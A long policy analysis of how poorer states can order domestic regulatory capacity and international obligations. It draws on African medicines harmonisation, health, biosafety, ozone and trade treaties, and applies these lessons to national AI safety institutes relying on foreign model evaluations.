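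The comparison makes ZaZiBoNa look faster than it is, because the 12 months end with a recommendation, and patients cannot buy a medicine until a national regulator registers it. The 12 months also exclude any time an application spent with national regulators before the joint assessment. Dube-Mwedzi and Suleman found a median of five months between recommendation and registration, against a target of three. Together, the two stages would take about 17 months, or over 500 days. This figure is rough because the two medians come from different sets of products, but it removes much of the apparent advantage.

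When Sithole and colleagues surveyed the scheme's nine active regulators in 2021, only two said that it led to faster approval, and eight said they had too few staff for the work. Expert committees in different countries meet on different dates, and some regulators sent the agreed questions to companies late or not at all. A company might then hear from Botswana in March and from Malawi in June about the same product, and lose the chance to enter both markets at once.

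By June 2022, seven regulators had registered 152 of the 235 products assessed in the first five years. The other 83 may include products that received a negative recommendation or that companies withdrew. Of the 203 applications that ZaZiBoNa had completed by October 2019, 20 percent received a negative recommendation and companies withdrew another 24 percent. A joint report helps a regulator as much when it leads to the refusal of a bad medicine as when it leads to the approval of a good one.

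Similar delays occur elsewhere on the continent. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 documents on regional schemes, eight of which mentioned slow national action after a joint recommendation. In East Africa the median time for a joint review fell from 553 to 259 days, but each country must still make its own decision afterwards. The paper did not assess the quality of the studies it covered.

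### Did the members become more capable?

All nine active regulators in ZaZiBoNa told Sithole and colleagues that the scheme had improved their ability to assess medicines. Zimbabwe's assessors gained experience with active ingredients and with biological medicines, which are made from living cells and are harder to evaluate. These claims are plausible because the assessors worked on real applications, and colleagues and the WHO checked their results. But the claims are self-reports from officials who were their regulators' contacts for the scheme, and two of the researchers belonged to Zimbabwe's regulator, which provides the scheme's coordinators.

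Membership status is a harder test. In 2020 the scheme had nine active members, and four other countries (Angola, Eswatini, Madagascar and Seychelles) took part without assessing medicines. By 2024 all 16 countries had some form of membership, but *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* lists the same nine as active. Watching others assess medicines does not seem to have been enough to make the four active members, though they may have improved without reaching the threshold, and a new law could take longer than four years to pass.

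The WHO's grades are more encouraging. It placed Tanzania's regulator at level 3 in 2018 and Zimbabwe's in 2024. These two members contributed the most assessors to the scheme, so the practice may have helped their regulators, or their regulators may have already been strong enough to supply that many. Tanzania also belongs to the East African scheme, so it is difficult to credit its grade to either scheme.

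It may not matter that Seychelles has stayed a non-active member. A country of just over 100,000 people would gain little from training a specialist for each kind of medicine if it could read reliable reports from its neighbours. It still needs enough expertise to know which reports to trust and when a product raises a local problem. Permanent reliance becomes dangerous if the neighbours stop sharing reports or assess only the medicines they need themselves.

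Training staff can conflict with producing good assessments. Members sometimes sent inexperienced assessors to ZaZiBoNa, partly so that they could learn, and Sithole and colleagues saw this as a weakness. They recommended training assessors separately, so that only competent staff would do the joint assessments. That would probably make ZaZiBoNa's recommendations faster and more reliable, but beginners would lose the real cases that may have taught them most. A compromise would be to pair each beginner with an experienced assessor who remains responsible for the report.

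Reliance can also benefit the stronger members. SAHPRA (2026), the South African regulator, now has a reliance route for products assessed through ZaZiBoNa. South Africa has more assessors than most of its partners but is willing to use work that much smaller agencies contributed to. Because the partners use common templates and the WHO checks the reports, SAHPRA does not have to judge each country's work separately.

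### Reliance applied to an AI evaluation

An AI institute could use a foreign evaluation in much the same way. Suppose Kenya's government wants to use a commercial AI model to answer farmers' questions by text message in Kiswahili and take payments for seed. Suppose also that the British institute has tested the model and found that it can help an amateur break into company networks.

Kenyan officials would first have to establish that the model they are dealing with is the one the British tested. This is harder than with medicines, because a regulator can buy a box of tablets and analyse them, but a developer can change a model on its own servers without changing its name. Kenya would therefore need to know which version the British tested and have the developer promise notice of any changes, since the assessment may not apply to a changed model.

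The finding about hacking should transfer well. A model that can find a weakness in a piece of banking software can do so whether the bank is in Leeds or Mombasa. Kenyan testers would gain little by repeating an expensive test, and could spend their time finding out which local banks use the software. They would still need to assess how much harm the ability could do in Kenya, since that depends on who can get access to the model and how well the banks protect themselves.

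A reassuring result deserves less trust than a warning, because someone with better tools might, a few months later, draw out an ability that the British testers missed. So an agency that relies on others' tests can accept a well-documented warning fairly readily, but should treat a clean result as provisional and ask how hard the testers tried.

The British report is a poor guide to how the model behaves in Kiswahili. It may not cover the language at all, and the joint exercises found that safeguards which hold in English are often weaker in other languages. Medicines have a milder version of this problem, since a label in the wrong language does not change the tablet. The countries of southern Africa use English, French and Portuguese, and *Outer packaging labelling of medicines in Southern African Development Community (SADC) countries* compares the national labelling rules that a common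 guideline is meant to replace.

The service would also be new, because the farming ministry would add its own instructions, connect the model to a payment system and perhaps give it a database of pesticides. A model that is harmless in a chat window could then send a farmer's money to the wrong account or recommend a chemical that Kenya has banned, and foreign institutes are unlikely to test for these errors.

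Kenya could handle all this with something like an abridged review. It would accept the British finding on hacking, check the version, and focus its own effort on the Kiswahili answers and the payment system. It would need Kiswahili speakers, agricultural advisers and a few engineers for this work. That is a much more realistic team for a new institute than one that can test for every dangerous ability. Its staff have already done some of this work in the joint exercises.

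Drug companies and merging companies consent to sharing because they need approval, but an AI developer usually doesn't need it. Kenya's government can still decline to buy the model, and could make the purchase conditional on seeing the British report. One ministry's contract may not persuade a large developer. Several countries buying together would have more influence, though ZaZiBoNa's experience suggests that they would also have to decide together. One of the most common complaints drug companies made to Dube-Mwedzi and Suleman about the scheme was that it had not let them enter several markets at the same time.

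## What are the arguments for and against building domestic capacity first?

A state needs some capacity before it accepts duties to enforce rules or test models, but it gains little by staying out of negotiations until it has that capacity. The best-developed theory that capacity comes first describes large, rich markets and applies only loosely to poor states. Even in those markets, some governments built capacity because of foreign rules or through joint arrangements, so the evidence does not support a strict rule that capacity must come before cooperation.

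### The case for capacity first

Suppose a government with no AI testers signs an agreement to evaluate every powerful model before its ministries use it, and to share the results with the other members. It might copy the developer's own safety report or send nothing. The other members would soon stop trusting its reports, and its ministries would learn that they could ignore the rule. If the government had hired testers before signing, it would know which duties it could carry out and what help to ask for in return. It would also have something to offer, which matters when cooperation is voluntary, and its few specialists would have spent their time building an agency instead of attending international meetings.

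A theory from the political scientists David Bach and Abraham Newman supports this view. Their 2008 paper, *Governing Lipitor and Listerine*, defines regulatory capacity as the ability to make market rules, put them into effect and monitor whether firms comply. This capacity depends on the number and expertise of a regulator's staff, its legal power to punish, and how much authority over the market is concentrated in one body. The power to keep a product off the market is especially important. By this definition, most AI safety institutes have little regulatory capacity, however good their testers are, because they can't punish anyone.

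The theory predicts how two large markets, A and B, will deal with an industry that sells in both.

| | A has low capacity | A has high capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **B has low capacity** | Firms and buyers sort things out without regulators | A applies its rules abroad |
| **B has high capacity** | B applies its rules abroad | The regulators cooperate |

Where neither side has capacity, or those that have it choose not to use it, the market is left to itself. Bach and Newman expect this in new industries at the technological frontier. This fairly describes much of AI safety, since companies still run many of the safety assessments of their own products, as the UN's scientific panel noted in a report covered by The Next Web (2026).

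If only one side has a capable regulator, that regulator has no counterpart to work with. It can still protect its own consumers by requiring foreign firms to follow its rules if they want to sell in its market. Once the other side also has a capable regulator, cooperation becomes attractive, because policing foreign firms without help is expensive and the second regulator can now make costly demands of its own.

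Capacity also takes time to build, so regulators usually have to handle new problems using institutions designed for older ones. *Even Giants Need a Club* (Bach and Newman 2005) mentions the early reforms that gave the United States an independent civil service, which the New Deal relied on forty years later. Similarly, a government needs to hire testers before an AI crisis if it is to have their help in managing it.

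### Medicines and cosmetics

The United States was far ahead in regulating medicines. Congress passed a drug safety law in 1906 and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over the industry in 1938. Britain and Germany still relied on voluntary reporting run by drug companies in the 1960s, when thalidomide, a German morning-sickness drug that the FDA had refused to approve, harmed more than 8,000 infants around the world. For decades the FDA required foreign companies to go through the American approval process and inspected their factories, much as the theory predicts.

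Europe slowly caught up. A 1965 directive required members of the European Community to regulate medicines formally, national regulators began to meet in a standing committee in 1983, and a 1993 directive created a European agency. In the early 1990s the FDA opened an international office and lifted restrictions on sharing information with foreign regulators. In 1991 it joined the European and Japanese authorities in a project to harmonise how companies test medicines. They later agreed on a common format for applications, although each regulator still makes its own decision.

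Market size does not explain why the United States began to share its influence. Between 1990 and 2003, the American share of world medicine sales rose from 31 to 49 percent while the EU's fell from 38 to 28 percent, which should have made the United States more dominant.

The timing does not fit the theory neatly, because the joint project began two years before the directive that created Europe's agency, when European capacity was growing but incomplete. American drug companies had also complained for years that slow approvals at home put them at a disadvantage. Europe's new capacity probably made cooperation possible, and pressure from industry helped bring it about.

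In cosmetics, by contrast, Europe had more influence than the United States. American law gave the FDA no power to approve cosmetics before sale, except for colourings, and the industry reviewed its own ingredients. The European Community adopted lists of permitted, restricted and banned ingredients in 1976 and later added expert committees. Governments in Southeast Asia and South America then adopted European rules, while Japan and China moved towards them. Western Europe had 29 percent of the world market in 2006 and North America 21 percent, a gap that seems too small to explain the difference in influence.

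U.S. and European cosmetics regulators met several times but achieved little until they turned to alternatives to animal testing. The United States had set up a body to certify these new methods in response to European rules. Canada and Japan also joined the talks. Canada's cosmetics market is small, but its health ministry had long regulated cosmetics. China and Brazil, which had two of the largest markets but young regulators, did not take part.

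Among these cases, Canada's seat is the best sign that a country with a small market can gain a place through competence. But it is only one case, and Canada is rich and has close ties to the other countries.

### What the theory implies for a poor state

Bach and Newman write about leading markets and claim only to identify what makes cooperation more likely. In their account, capacity lets a country use the power that comes from a large market. A small, poor country has much less of that power. If Malawi built an excellent AI institute and set strict rules, a developer could stop selling there and lose almost no revenue. Malawi would have better reasons to build the institute, such as choosing safer models for its ministries, but it should not expect the institute to change international rules.

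The theory also assumes that governments get their power from controlling access to buyers. In AI, the developers' home government can also interfere with supply, as Britain found in 2026 despite its skilled testers.

### Rules on paper

A second argument for building capacity first is that weak states often end up with rules and agencies that exist only on paper. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes how governments copy the outward form of successful institutions without gaining the ability to do the work, a pattern it calls isomorphic mimicry. In the Solomon Islands, an international mission spent millions of dollars building a modern courthouse and jail. The courts used the courthouse twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

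Mozambique reformed its budget system so thoroughly that it compared well with almost every other African country on an assessment designed by donors. But it averaged a B for its laws and formal procedures and only a C for what officials did with them. Officials said that the new system required management skills they lacked, and that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

Pritchett and colleagues think imitation lasts because it benefits both donors and governments. A donor can show that it paid for a new law and training sessions, and the government can show that it is reforming. In AI safety, a country could easily have an institute with a director, a website and a seat in an international network, but no one who has ever tested a model.

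Another danger is giving a weak agency work that is too hard for it, too soon, which Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) call premature load bearing. *Capability Traps?* argues that the damage can outlast the first failure. The overloaded agency may lose some of the ability it had, and people stop believing in the reform. A treaty that required every member to test advanced models within a year could overload a new institute in this way.

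This is a good argument against taking on demanding duties early, but a weaker one for building a national institute first, because the institute can be an imitation too. The Solomon Islands courthouse was also meant to build domestic capacity. Pritchett and colleagues are not confident that training solves the problem either, since well-trained people still fail in an organisation given impossible work. They would prefer governments to start from a local problem and find out what works.

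They make an exception for problems that have the same technical solution everywhere, such as vaccination. Some AI safety problems are like this. A setting that stops a model from leaking private messages in London should also work in Lima, so Peru has no reason to rediscover it. Deciding whether a ministry may use a chatbot to advise people on their benefits is more like running a court, because it depends on local law, languages and officials.

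Their estimates of how slowly states improve are also evidence against a strict rule that states must build capacity first. Using three measures of government performance in 2008, they assumed that each country had improved at a steady pace since independence and calculated how long it would take to match Singapore. The average for the 15 weakest countries was 672 years. This projection is crude, and it covers whole governments, though a weak state can still have one good agency. But if every state had to become highly capable before joining an agreement, some would never join.

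### What officials said in New Delhi

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that standards and laws would be "just strong on paper" without an agency to enforce them. He wanted each country in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to strengthen itself domestically first and then learn from the others, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

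Malaysia has not followed that order strictly. It established the ASEAN AI Safety Network while chairing ASEAN in 2025, before its own AI bill had reached parliament. The moderator praised this as a "dual-track approach", which seems to describe Malaysia's policy better than "capacity first" does.

Sangbu Kim, a vice-president of the World Bank, told the same session that developing countries should design safety into their AI systems from the start. But he added that a country with little capacity can hardly foresee new kinds of attack. He thought the only way to keep up was to work closely with advanced governments and companies, for example by learning from firms that attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

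### The cost of waiting

A state that builds domestic capacity first may find that others have already written the rules. In September 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* counted the members of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none.

The count shows that most of the world was absent, but not why. Some governments may have lacked the capacity to take part. Others may never have been invited, a problem that more capacity would not have solved. The count also leaves out agreements reached within the UN, where every state has a seat, and it predates the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

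Poorer governments have become more vocal. At the UN debate in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022 (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026). The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo said that developing countries should not be "mere recipients" of standards they had little part in shaping.

Early technical choices can be hard to change once companies and governments have built their work around them. Participants in a February 2026 discussion of AI diplomacy called technical standards a "hidden power" and worried that developing countries could become locked into others' regulations, according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026). If the first international standard for testing safeguards required tests only in English, developers would design their tests around it and laboratories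 would buy matching software. If a government asked for Amharic tests five years later, those developers and laboratories would have to pay to change their tests and software.

At the New Delhi session, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, gave an example from aviation. After a very large aircraft takes off, the next one has to wait for the disturbed air to settle. Each country could choose its own safe distance, but airlines would then face different rules at every airport. So Singapore needs both the expertise to test what is safe and a part in the talks that make the rules compatible.

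A supporter of building capacity first could reply that a seat without expertise is worth little. ASEAN countries had their own scientific body for cosmetics, but Bach and Newman found from its minutes that it routinely deferred to the European Commission. Although the ASEAN countries had a seat, their 2003 cosmetics directive essentially copied European rules.

This may have been a reasonable trade-off, since smaller members such as Laos and Brunei got a list of dangerous ingredients that they could hardly have compiled alone. But the list came from European scientists and reflected European priorities. Similarly, a country that copied a list of AI dangers could be well protected against cyberattacks but not against fraud in its own languages.

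### How arrangements can build capacity

International arrangements can also help create the capacity they require. A finance minister who has refused for years to pay for AI testers may agree once the country has a duty to report incidents. Members can receive training, and joint work gives new staff practice on real cases.

In some of Bach and Newman's own cases, international cooperation or foreign rules helped build domestic capacity. The EU sent experts to Southeast Asia to help write the cosmetics directive, and officials from nine ASEAN countries later went to Europe for training. The United States set up its body for alternatives to animal testing in response to European rules. In medicines, European governments built much of their regulatory capacity after the 1965 directive placed a shared obligation on them, and their national systems later became the basis of a European one.

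The European example has limits, though, because the governments that carried out the 1965 directive already had working courts and ministries, trained scientists and tax revenue. The thalidomide scandal had also given them a strong reason to act, yet they still used exemptions to delay later steps towards a common system. The same directive might have produced only unenforceable rules in a state with few pharmacists and no laboratory.

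Southern Africa's medicines scheme shows a similar limit, since observers did not become active members by watching joint assessments. A duty probably builds capacity when it requires slightly more than an agency can already do and the agency gets help with the rest. If it requires far more, the agency is likely to pretend to comply. Treaties on health, trade and nuclear safety provide a much longer record of this than AI agreements do.

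### The speed of AI

Europe took 28 years to get from its first medicines directive to the law that created its medicines agency. A government that built AI capacity at that pace would be ready in the 2050s. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, said in New Delhi that AI is moving much faster than policy usually does, and that developers should occasionally pause to test and audit their systems. Without such pauses, a state that waits until it is ready to cooperate might always be preparing for the previous generation of models.

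An AI institute can be built much faster than a medicines agency, at least in a rich country. Britain's institute was running joint tests within a year of its announcement. But Britain could hire from a large pool of AI specialists and pay for computing, and countries without these advantages would take longer.

The speed of AI development is also a reason to be careful about what goes into an early agreement. A list of approved tests could be out of date before every member has ratified it, while a requirement that each government name an office to receive urgent warnings would stay useful for years. That requirement is also easy to meet, so a state could accept it before it has any testers.

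### The UN's five tiers of AI maturity

In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the Secretary-General proposes dividing countries into five tiers to describe how they build AI capacity over time.

| Tier | Name | Typical country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI nascent | Few experts, weak electricity and internet connections, and usually no national strategy |
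| 1 | AI experimenters | Some computing at universities or in government, and pilot projects |
| 2 | AI ready | Mid-sized computing centres, active start-ups and a strategy in use |
| 3 | AI-enabled | Wide use of AI in government and business |
| 4 | AI developers | Builds large models and does leading research |

In 2024, 59 percent of UN members and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The Secretary-General estimates that a group of countries could move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years with money from a proposed fund. That is far shorter than the centuries Pritchett and colleagues calculated, mainly because the goal is much smaller. A tier 1 country needs only a national AI centre and some trained people, and the rest of its government can stay weak. The estimate is still a forecast, and it depends on voluntary donations.

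To leave tier 0, a country needs a minimum of skills, computing, data and models, along with a national strategy and international collaboration. The Secretary-General expects this minimum to let states "participate meaningfully" in international discussions of AI rules and standards. Because collaboration is part of the minimum, a country that refused to work with others until it reached the minimum would never reach it. The Secretary-General's expectation is therefore not a clear argument for building capacity before joining in.

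The model makes more sense as a description of domestic capacity and international participation growing together. A tier 0 country might begin by sending two officials to a working group and borrowing computing time from a partner. Its contribution would be small at first and grow as it trained more people. Influence still seems to come late in the model, since countries become active in developing international standards only on the way to tier 4.

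The model is less useful for AI safety than for economic planning. It ranks countries by computing, data, workforce, strategy, digital economy and international ties, but not by whether they can test an AI system for dangerous behaviour. A country could reach tier 3 and use AI in every hospital without having anyone who can evaluate those systems. Another could have little computing power but still have a small, skilled team that tests chatbots in local languages.

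### Capacity to negotiate, comply and test

Much of the disagreement about sequencing arises because people use "capacity" to mean three different abilities. Suppose governments are drafting an agreement that requires each member to warn the others about serious AI incidents and to test powerful models before its own agencies use them.

To negotiate, a country needs a few officials who understand both the technology and the country's interests. They have to notice, for instance, if a draft defines "incident" so narrowly that a wave of chatbot fraud in Bengali would not count. A small state can borrow some of this expertise from universities or share a delegation with its neighbours. It makes little sense to delay joining talks to build this kind of capacity first, because the country needs it while the text can still be changed, and officials learn part of the skill by attending.

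Experience in testing helps people negotiate, because someone who has run a test can tell when a proposed method will not work. Kenya's staff learned about the faults of automatic markers by checking Kiswahili answers, and could use that knowledge in talks about standards. But a government can send a delegate to such talks before it has its own laboratory.

To comply with an agreement, a country needs powers and procedures that match its duties. A duty to give incident warnings might require a law that makes companies report incidents, an office that is always open, and someone who can order a ministry to switch off a system. The Malaysian minister's point about enforcement applies best here. A country can still sign before everything is in place if the agreement gives it a later deadline and help to meet it. Otherwise, it should first establish the basic powers or accept only the duties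 it can already perform.

Testing models requires specialists, computing and access, which usually take a country the longest to acquire. According to The Next Web, the UN panel warned that poorer nations may be unable to inspect or audit the AI systems they depend on. But some countries may not need the full set of skills. The UN AI Advisory Body argues that a country needs a baseline ability to understand what AI can and can't do, even if it buys or borrows the technology. That baseline might be enough for an abridged review of foreign tests, as in the example of Kenya's farming service.

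Countries build testing skill best when they hire at home and cooperate abroad at the same time. A country learns little from a joint exercise if it has nobody to send, and a new tester who works alone will repeat mistakes that others have already corrected. Two or three permanent posts are probably enough to start. Security, however, has to come first, because partners will not share sensitive results until it is in place.

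## How did other treaties order capacity and obligations, and with what results?

Poorer states appear to have done best under treaties that gave them time and money along with their duties, or that let them choose their own dates. They did worst under the International Health Regulations, which gave every country five years to build a system for detecting outbreaks but created no fund to pay for it. The order of the steps may not explain the difference, because giving up a few chemicals, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone required, is much easier than running a network of laboratories.

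### Health: a duty for everyone and no fund

The International Health Regulations (2005) are a binding agreement on detecting and reporting dangerous outbreaks. They took effect in June 2007, and Articles 5 and 13 oblige each state to build "core capacities". For example, if several patients in a rural hospital die of an unknown fever, a nurse has to recognise the danger and know whom to tell. Someone has to get samples to a laboratory that can identify the virus, a national office has to warn the WHO, and a trained team has to reach the district. States had until June 2012 to build these capacities.

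Most states missed the deadline for building the capacities that the International Health Regulations require. According to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015), 42 of 193 states declared in 2012 that they had the capacities, and 118 obtained a two-year extension. By November 2014, only 64 claimed to have them. Another 81 had asked for two more years, and 48 had not told the WHO what they intended. A review committee advised the WHO to grant every request, even if a state's plan was inadequate, so missing the deadline had few consequences for a government. At the end of 2015, 127 of 192 countries still did not meet all the requirements, according to *Lessons learnt from implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Suthar, Allen and colleagues, 2017).

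None of the 47 states in the WHO's African region or the 11 in its South-East Asian region met the 2012 deadline, according to a presentation hosted by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. In the European region, 23 of 55 states met it. That region includes some poor countries in Central Asia, but a shortage of money can hardly explain every failure there.

The Regulations had no dedicated fund, and states promised to help one another "to the extent possible". The review committee listed "limited international solidarity" among the reasons for slow progress, along with low national spending, high staff turnover, wars, and the mistaken belief that only health ministries had to act. It added that governments had concentrated on extending the deadline instead of expanding their capacities.

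Money alone would not have been enough, because the Regulations describe what a country must achieve and little was known about how to achieve it. Suthar and colleagues tried to fill this gap by reviewing 51 articles on the experience of 77 countries. Only 14 of those countries were in Africa, where governments had the furthest to go.

### What outside experts found

Governments reported all of these figures themselves. *Toward a Common Secure Future*, a comparison of four inquiries into the West African Ebola epidemic, warns that even the count of 64 may be too high, since nobody had checked it. In 2016 the WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary process in which a country first assesses itself and outside experts then test its answers. The experts score each of 48 indicators from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity).

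Gupta, Kraemer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation*, examined the scores of 55 countries. On 43 of the 48 indicators, the median score was below 4, which indicates demonstrated capacity. Countries were weakest on drug-resistant infections and biosecurity. The researchers chose 4 as their standard and it is not in the Regulations, so a lower score does not prove a breach. The sample was also poorer than the world as a whole. Even so, the scores suggest that many countries could not do what they had promised, although the evaluations began only in 2016, almost four years after the original deadline.

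Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, compared countries' own scores with the outside experts' scores for the same year. In 2016 and 2017, governments rated themselves 20 points higher on a 100-point scale than the experts did, or one full level out of five. By 2022 and 2023, the gap had shrunk to 6 points. Governments may have become more candid once they knew that experts might visit, but the WHO had also rewritten both questionnaires to make them more alike, and different countries took part in different years. All the researchers work for the WHO, which designed both questionnaires.

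A good score also may not mean that a country is ready. Bishowkarma and colleagues acknowledge that studies of the COVID-19 pandemic found no clear link between a country's scores on either assessment and how well it coped.

Wealth is the best rival explanation for the poor results. Gupta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.81 between countries' overall scores and their income per head, where 1 is a perfect match, so poor countries might have fallen behind under any schedule. Among the 23 African countries, however, the correlation was only 0.17, too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small group. African countries differ less in income than countries worldwide, which would weaken the correlation, but governments' choices may also have mattered. Wealth could also explain the early successes, since many of the 42 states that were ready in 2012 probably had good laboratories before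 the Regulations existed.

The Regulations led states to become more open about outbreaks and to set up national focal points, offices that the WHO can reach at any hour. These were among the least demanding duties in the agreement. Yet setting up an office did not ensure that it would answer reliably. In 2025, the WHO sent governments 255 requests to verify reports of possible health threats and received an answer within 24 hours to only 61 percent of them, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*.

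Finance came much later. In 2024 the member states agreed to add a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024) describes as a way to provide predictable funding, particularly for developing countries. The change took effect in September 2025, more than 13 years after the original deadline, and 11 states rejected the amendments. It is too early to tell whether the mechanism will raise much money or improve laboratories. In 2025, 191 of 197 states assessed their own capacities, but Ramakrishnan criticizes the WHO's report to its members for not describing any trend.

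### Biosafety: money for writing the rules

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety covers trade in living genetically modified organisms. If a company wants to export modified maize seed for planting in Malawi, it must notify the Malawian government before the first shipment. The government then considers the risks, such as whether the maize could cross with local varieties, and allows or refuses the import. To do this, it needs a law, an office to receive applications, scientists who can judge a risk assessment, and inspectors. Governments adopted the Protocol in 2000 and it took effect in 2003. It set no common deadline for members to have a working system.

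The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, adopted a strategy in November 2000 to prepare countries for the Protocol before it took effect, according to CBD's *Report of the Evaluation of GEF Support for Biosafety* (2006). With GEF funding, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) helped governments draft national biosafety frameworks, which set out the laws and procedures a country would use. UNEP (2006) counted 124 countries in the drafting project but only eight in the demonstration projects that helped countries put a framework into practice.

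By May 2012, 121 countries had mostly finished drafting their national biosafety frameworks and had put the drafts online, according to UNEP's *National Biosafety Frameworks*. Another project offered 112 countries training and technical support in using the Protocol's information-sharing website, the Biosafety Clearing-House. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office puts that project's budget at $14.9 million, or about $133,000 per country.

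There appears to be no published count of how many of the frameworks worked, but the number of follow-up projects gives a rough idea of how much remained to be done. By August 2010 the GEF had approved 37 projects for implementing frameworks and related work, according to CBD's *Financial Mechanism and Resource Mobilization*. UNEP (2012) evaluated implementation projects in 15 countries. These projects were meant to turn a draft into a workable system and generally took four years or more. A country that needs a second project of that length before it can use its framework is still years from a workable system when it finishes the draft.

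Evaluators had already noticed the problem by 2005, after visiting 11 countries and reading 38 completed frameworks. According to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office, they concluded that the support had helped countries ratify the Protocol quickly, but that the projects had too little money and the work in each country was more complicated than expected. The Protocol had taken effect only a year or two earlier, so the evaluators could judge the drafting of the frameworks better than the results.

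A lack of demand could also explain why some frameworks remained drafts. A government that receives no applications to import modified seed has little reason to employ people to assess them. Modified crops are also politically contentious, and a country's agriculture ministry may want them while its environment ministry opposes them. In either case, more money for staff might have made little difference. Still, the projects paid for documents and received them, much as research on governments that copy the outward form of institutions would predict.

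### Ozone: time, money and a permanent office

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to stop making and using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, most famously the CFCs once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Rich countries had to end nearly all use of CFCs by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got a ten-year grace period. They had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007, and end it by 2010. These steps would show that a country was off course years before its final deadline, whereas the health rules had only one date for everything.

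Rich countries also agreed to pay to help developing countries comply, and set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to do this. China and India joined the Protocol only after the Fund existed. The Fund pays the extra cost of giving up a chemical. For example, if a refrigerator factory has to replace its equipment to use a different coolant, the Fund can cover the cost. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, of which 86 percent were complete, and had paid out about $3.9 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

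The ozone treaty's fund has approved $350 million for countries that use small amounts of the controlled chemicals, compared with $3.7 billion for the others. This split makes sense if the aim is to protect the ozone layer as cheaply as possible, but a fund designed to help the weakest governments would have to divide its money differently.

The Fund also supports small countries' governments directly, through national ozone units. Pakistan set up its unit inside the environment ministry in 1996. The unit oversees compliance with the Protocol and works with UN agencies to phase out the chemicals, with support for enforcement and monitoring data, according to UNDP's *Montreal Protocol Project Brief* (2025). Such a unit might license importers, train customs officers to recognise banned gases, and report the country's consumption every year. The Fund renews its support every few years, so a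 government can keep staff long enough for them to become good at the work. The biosafety projects, by contrast, generally ended when the draft was complete.

The Montreal Protocol had the best results of the five cases. Every state has ratified it, and by 2010 CFC production had ended for almost all uses. If countries keep to the rules, the ozone layer should return to its pre-1980 condition by the middle of this century, according to MOPAN, a group of governments that assesses international organisations.

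The Fund's own account of its success is less convincing. The Fund says it has cut greenhouse gases at a cost of seven cents per tonne, because many of the banned chemicals also warm the climate. It appears to have reached this figure by dividing its spending by all the emissions that developing countries avoided. This leaves out what factories and governments spent of their own money, and what would have happened without the Fund.

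A rival explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success is that the problem was unusually easy. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and some were developing substitutes to sell. The Protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so a government that refused to join risked losing its supply. These conditions probably matter a great deal, but they do not explain why large developing countries wanted a fund before joining. Factory owners who can't afford new equipment also have little use for a substitute.

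Scientists can also measure the gases in the air, which makes cheating hard to hide. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, which national reports had not shown. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

### Trade: from common duties to dates that members choose

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has tried two ways of ordering capacity and obligations. The first came out of the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that ended in 1994 and created the organisation. Members took on common rules on subjects such as food safety, patents and customs. Poorer members got extra years to comply, but their deadlines did not depend on whether they had the staff or money to do so.

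A government can cut a tariff by signing a document, but it needs laboratories and trained inspectors to follow food safety rules. *WTO's Special Burden on Less Developed Countries* gives examples of the cost. Hungary spent more than $40 million on slaughterhouse hygiene alone. Mexico spent more than $30 million on its patent and copyright system, which was already better than those of most of the poorest countries. Customs reform had about 16 elements, and each could cost more than $2.5 million.

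The total cost for just three of the agreements was about $150 million. That was more than the entire annual development budget in eight of the 12 least developed countries with available figures. The total is a rough guide because it is based on a few projects, mostly in countries that had more to start with. A small country would need fewer slaughterhouses than Hungary, but it might have to build some systems from scratch.

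Complaints went beyond cost. Finger and Schuler (1999), in *Implementation of Uruguay Round commitments*, summarise the message of the rules to poor countries as "Do it my way!" Many of those countries had lacked the capacity to take much part in the talks, so they felt no ownership of the reforms. Finger and Wilson, in *Implementing a WTO Agreement on Trade Facilitation*, describe a widespread view that the round had created a worse "implementation problem" than any earlier trade agreement.

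The Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in February 2017, aims to move goods across borders faster. It is the first WTO agreement in which developing members set their own timetables according to their capacity, as Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026) explains. Each government sorts the provisions into three categories:

| Category | When the duty applies |
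|---|---|
| A | When the agreement takes effect, or a year later for the least developed countries |
| B | On a later date that the member chooses |
| C | On a later date that the member chooses, and after it has received outside help |

The customs service of Tamura, a hypothetical landlocked country, already publishes import rules and fees on a website, as the agreement requires, so the government puts that provision in category A.

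Traders also have a right to ask, before shipping their goods, how customs will classify them. Tamura has no procedure for such rulings. It needs a new regulation and three trained officials, which it can afford, so it chooses category B and sets a date two years away.

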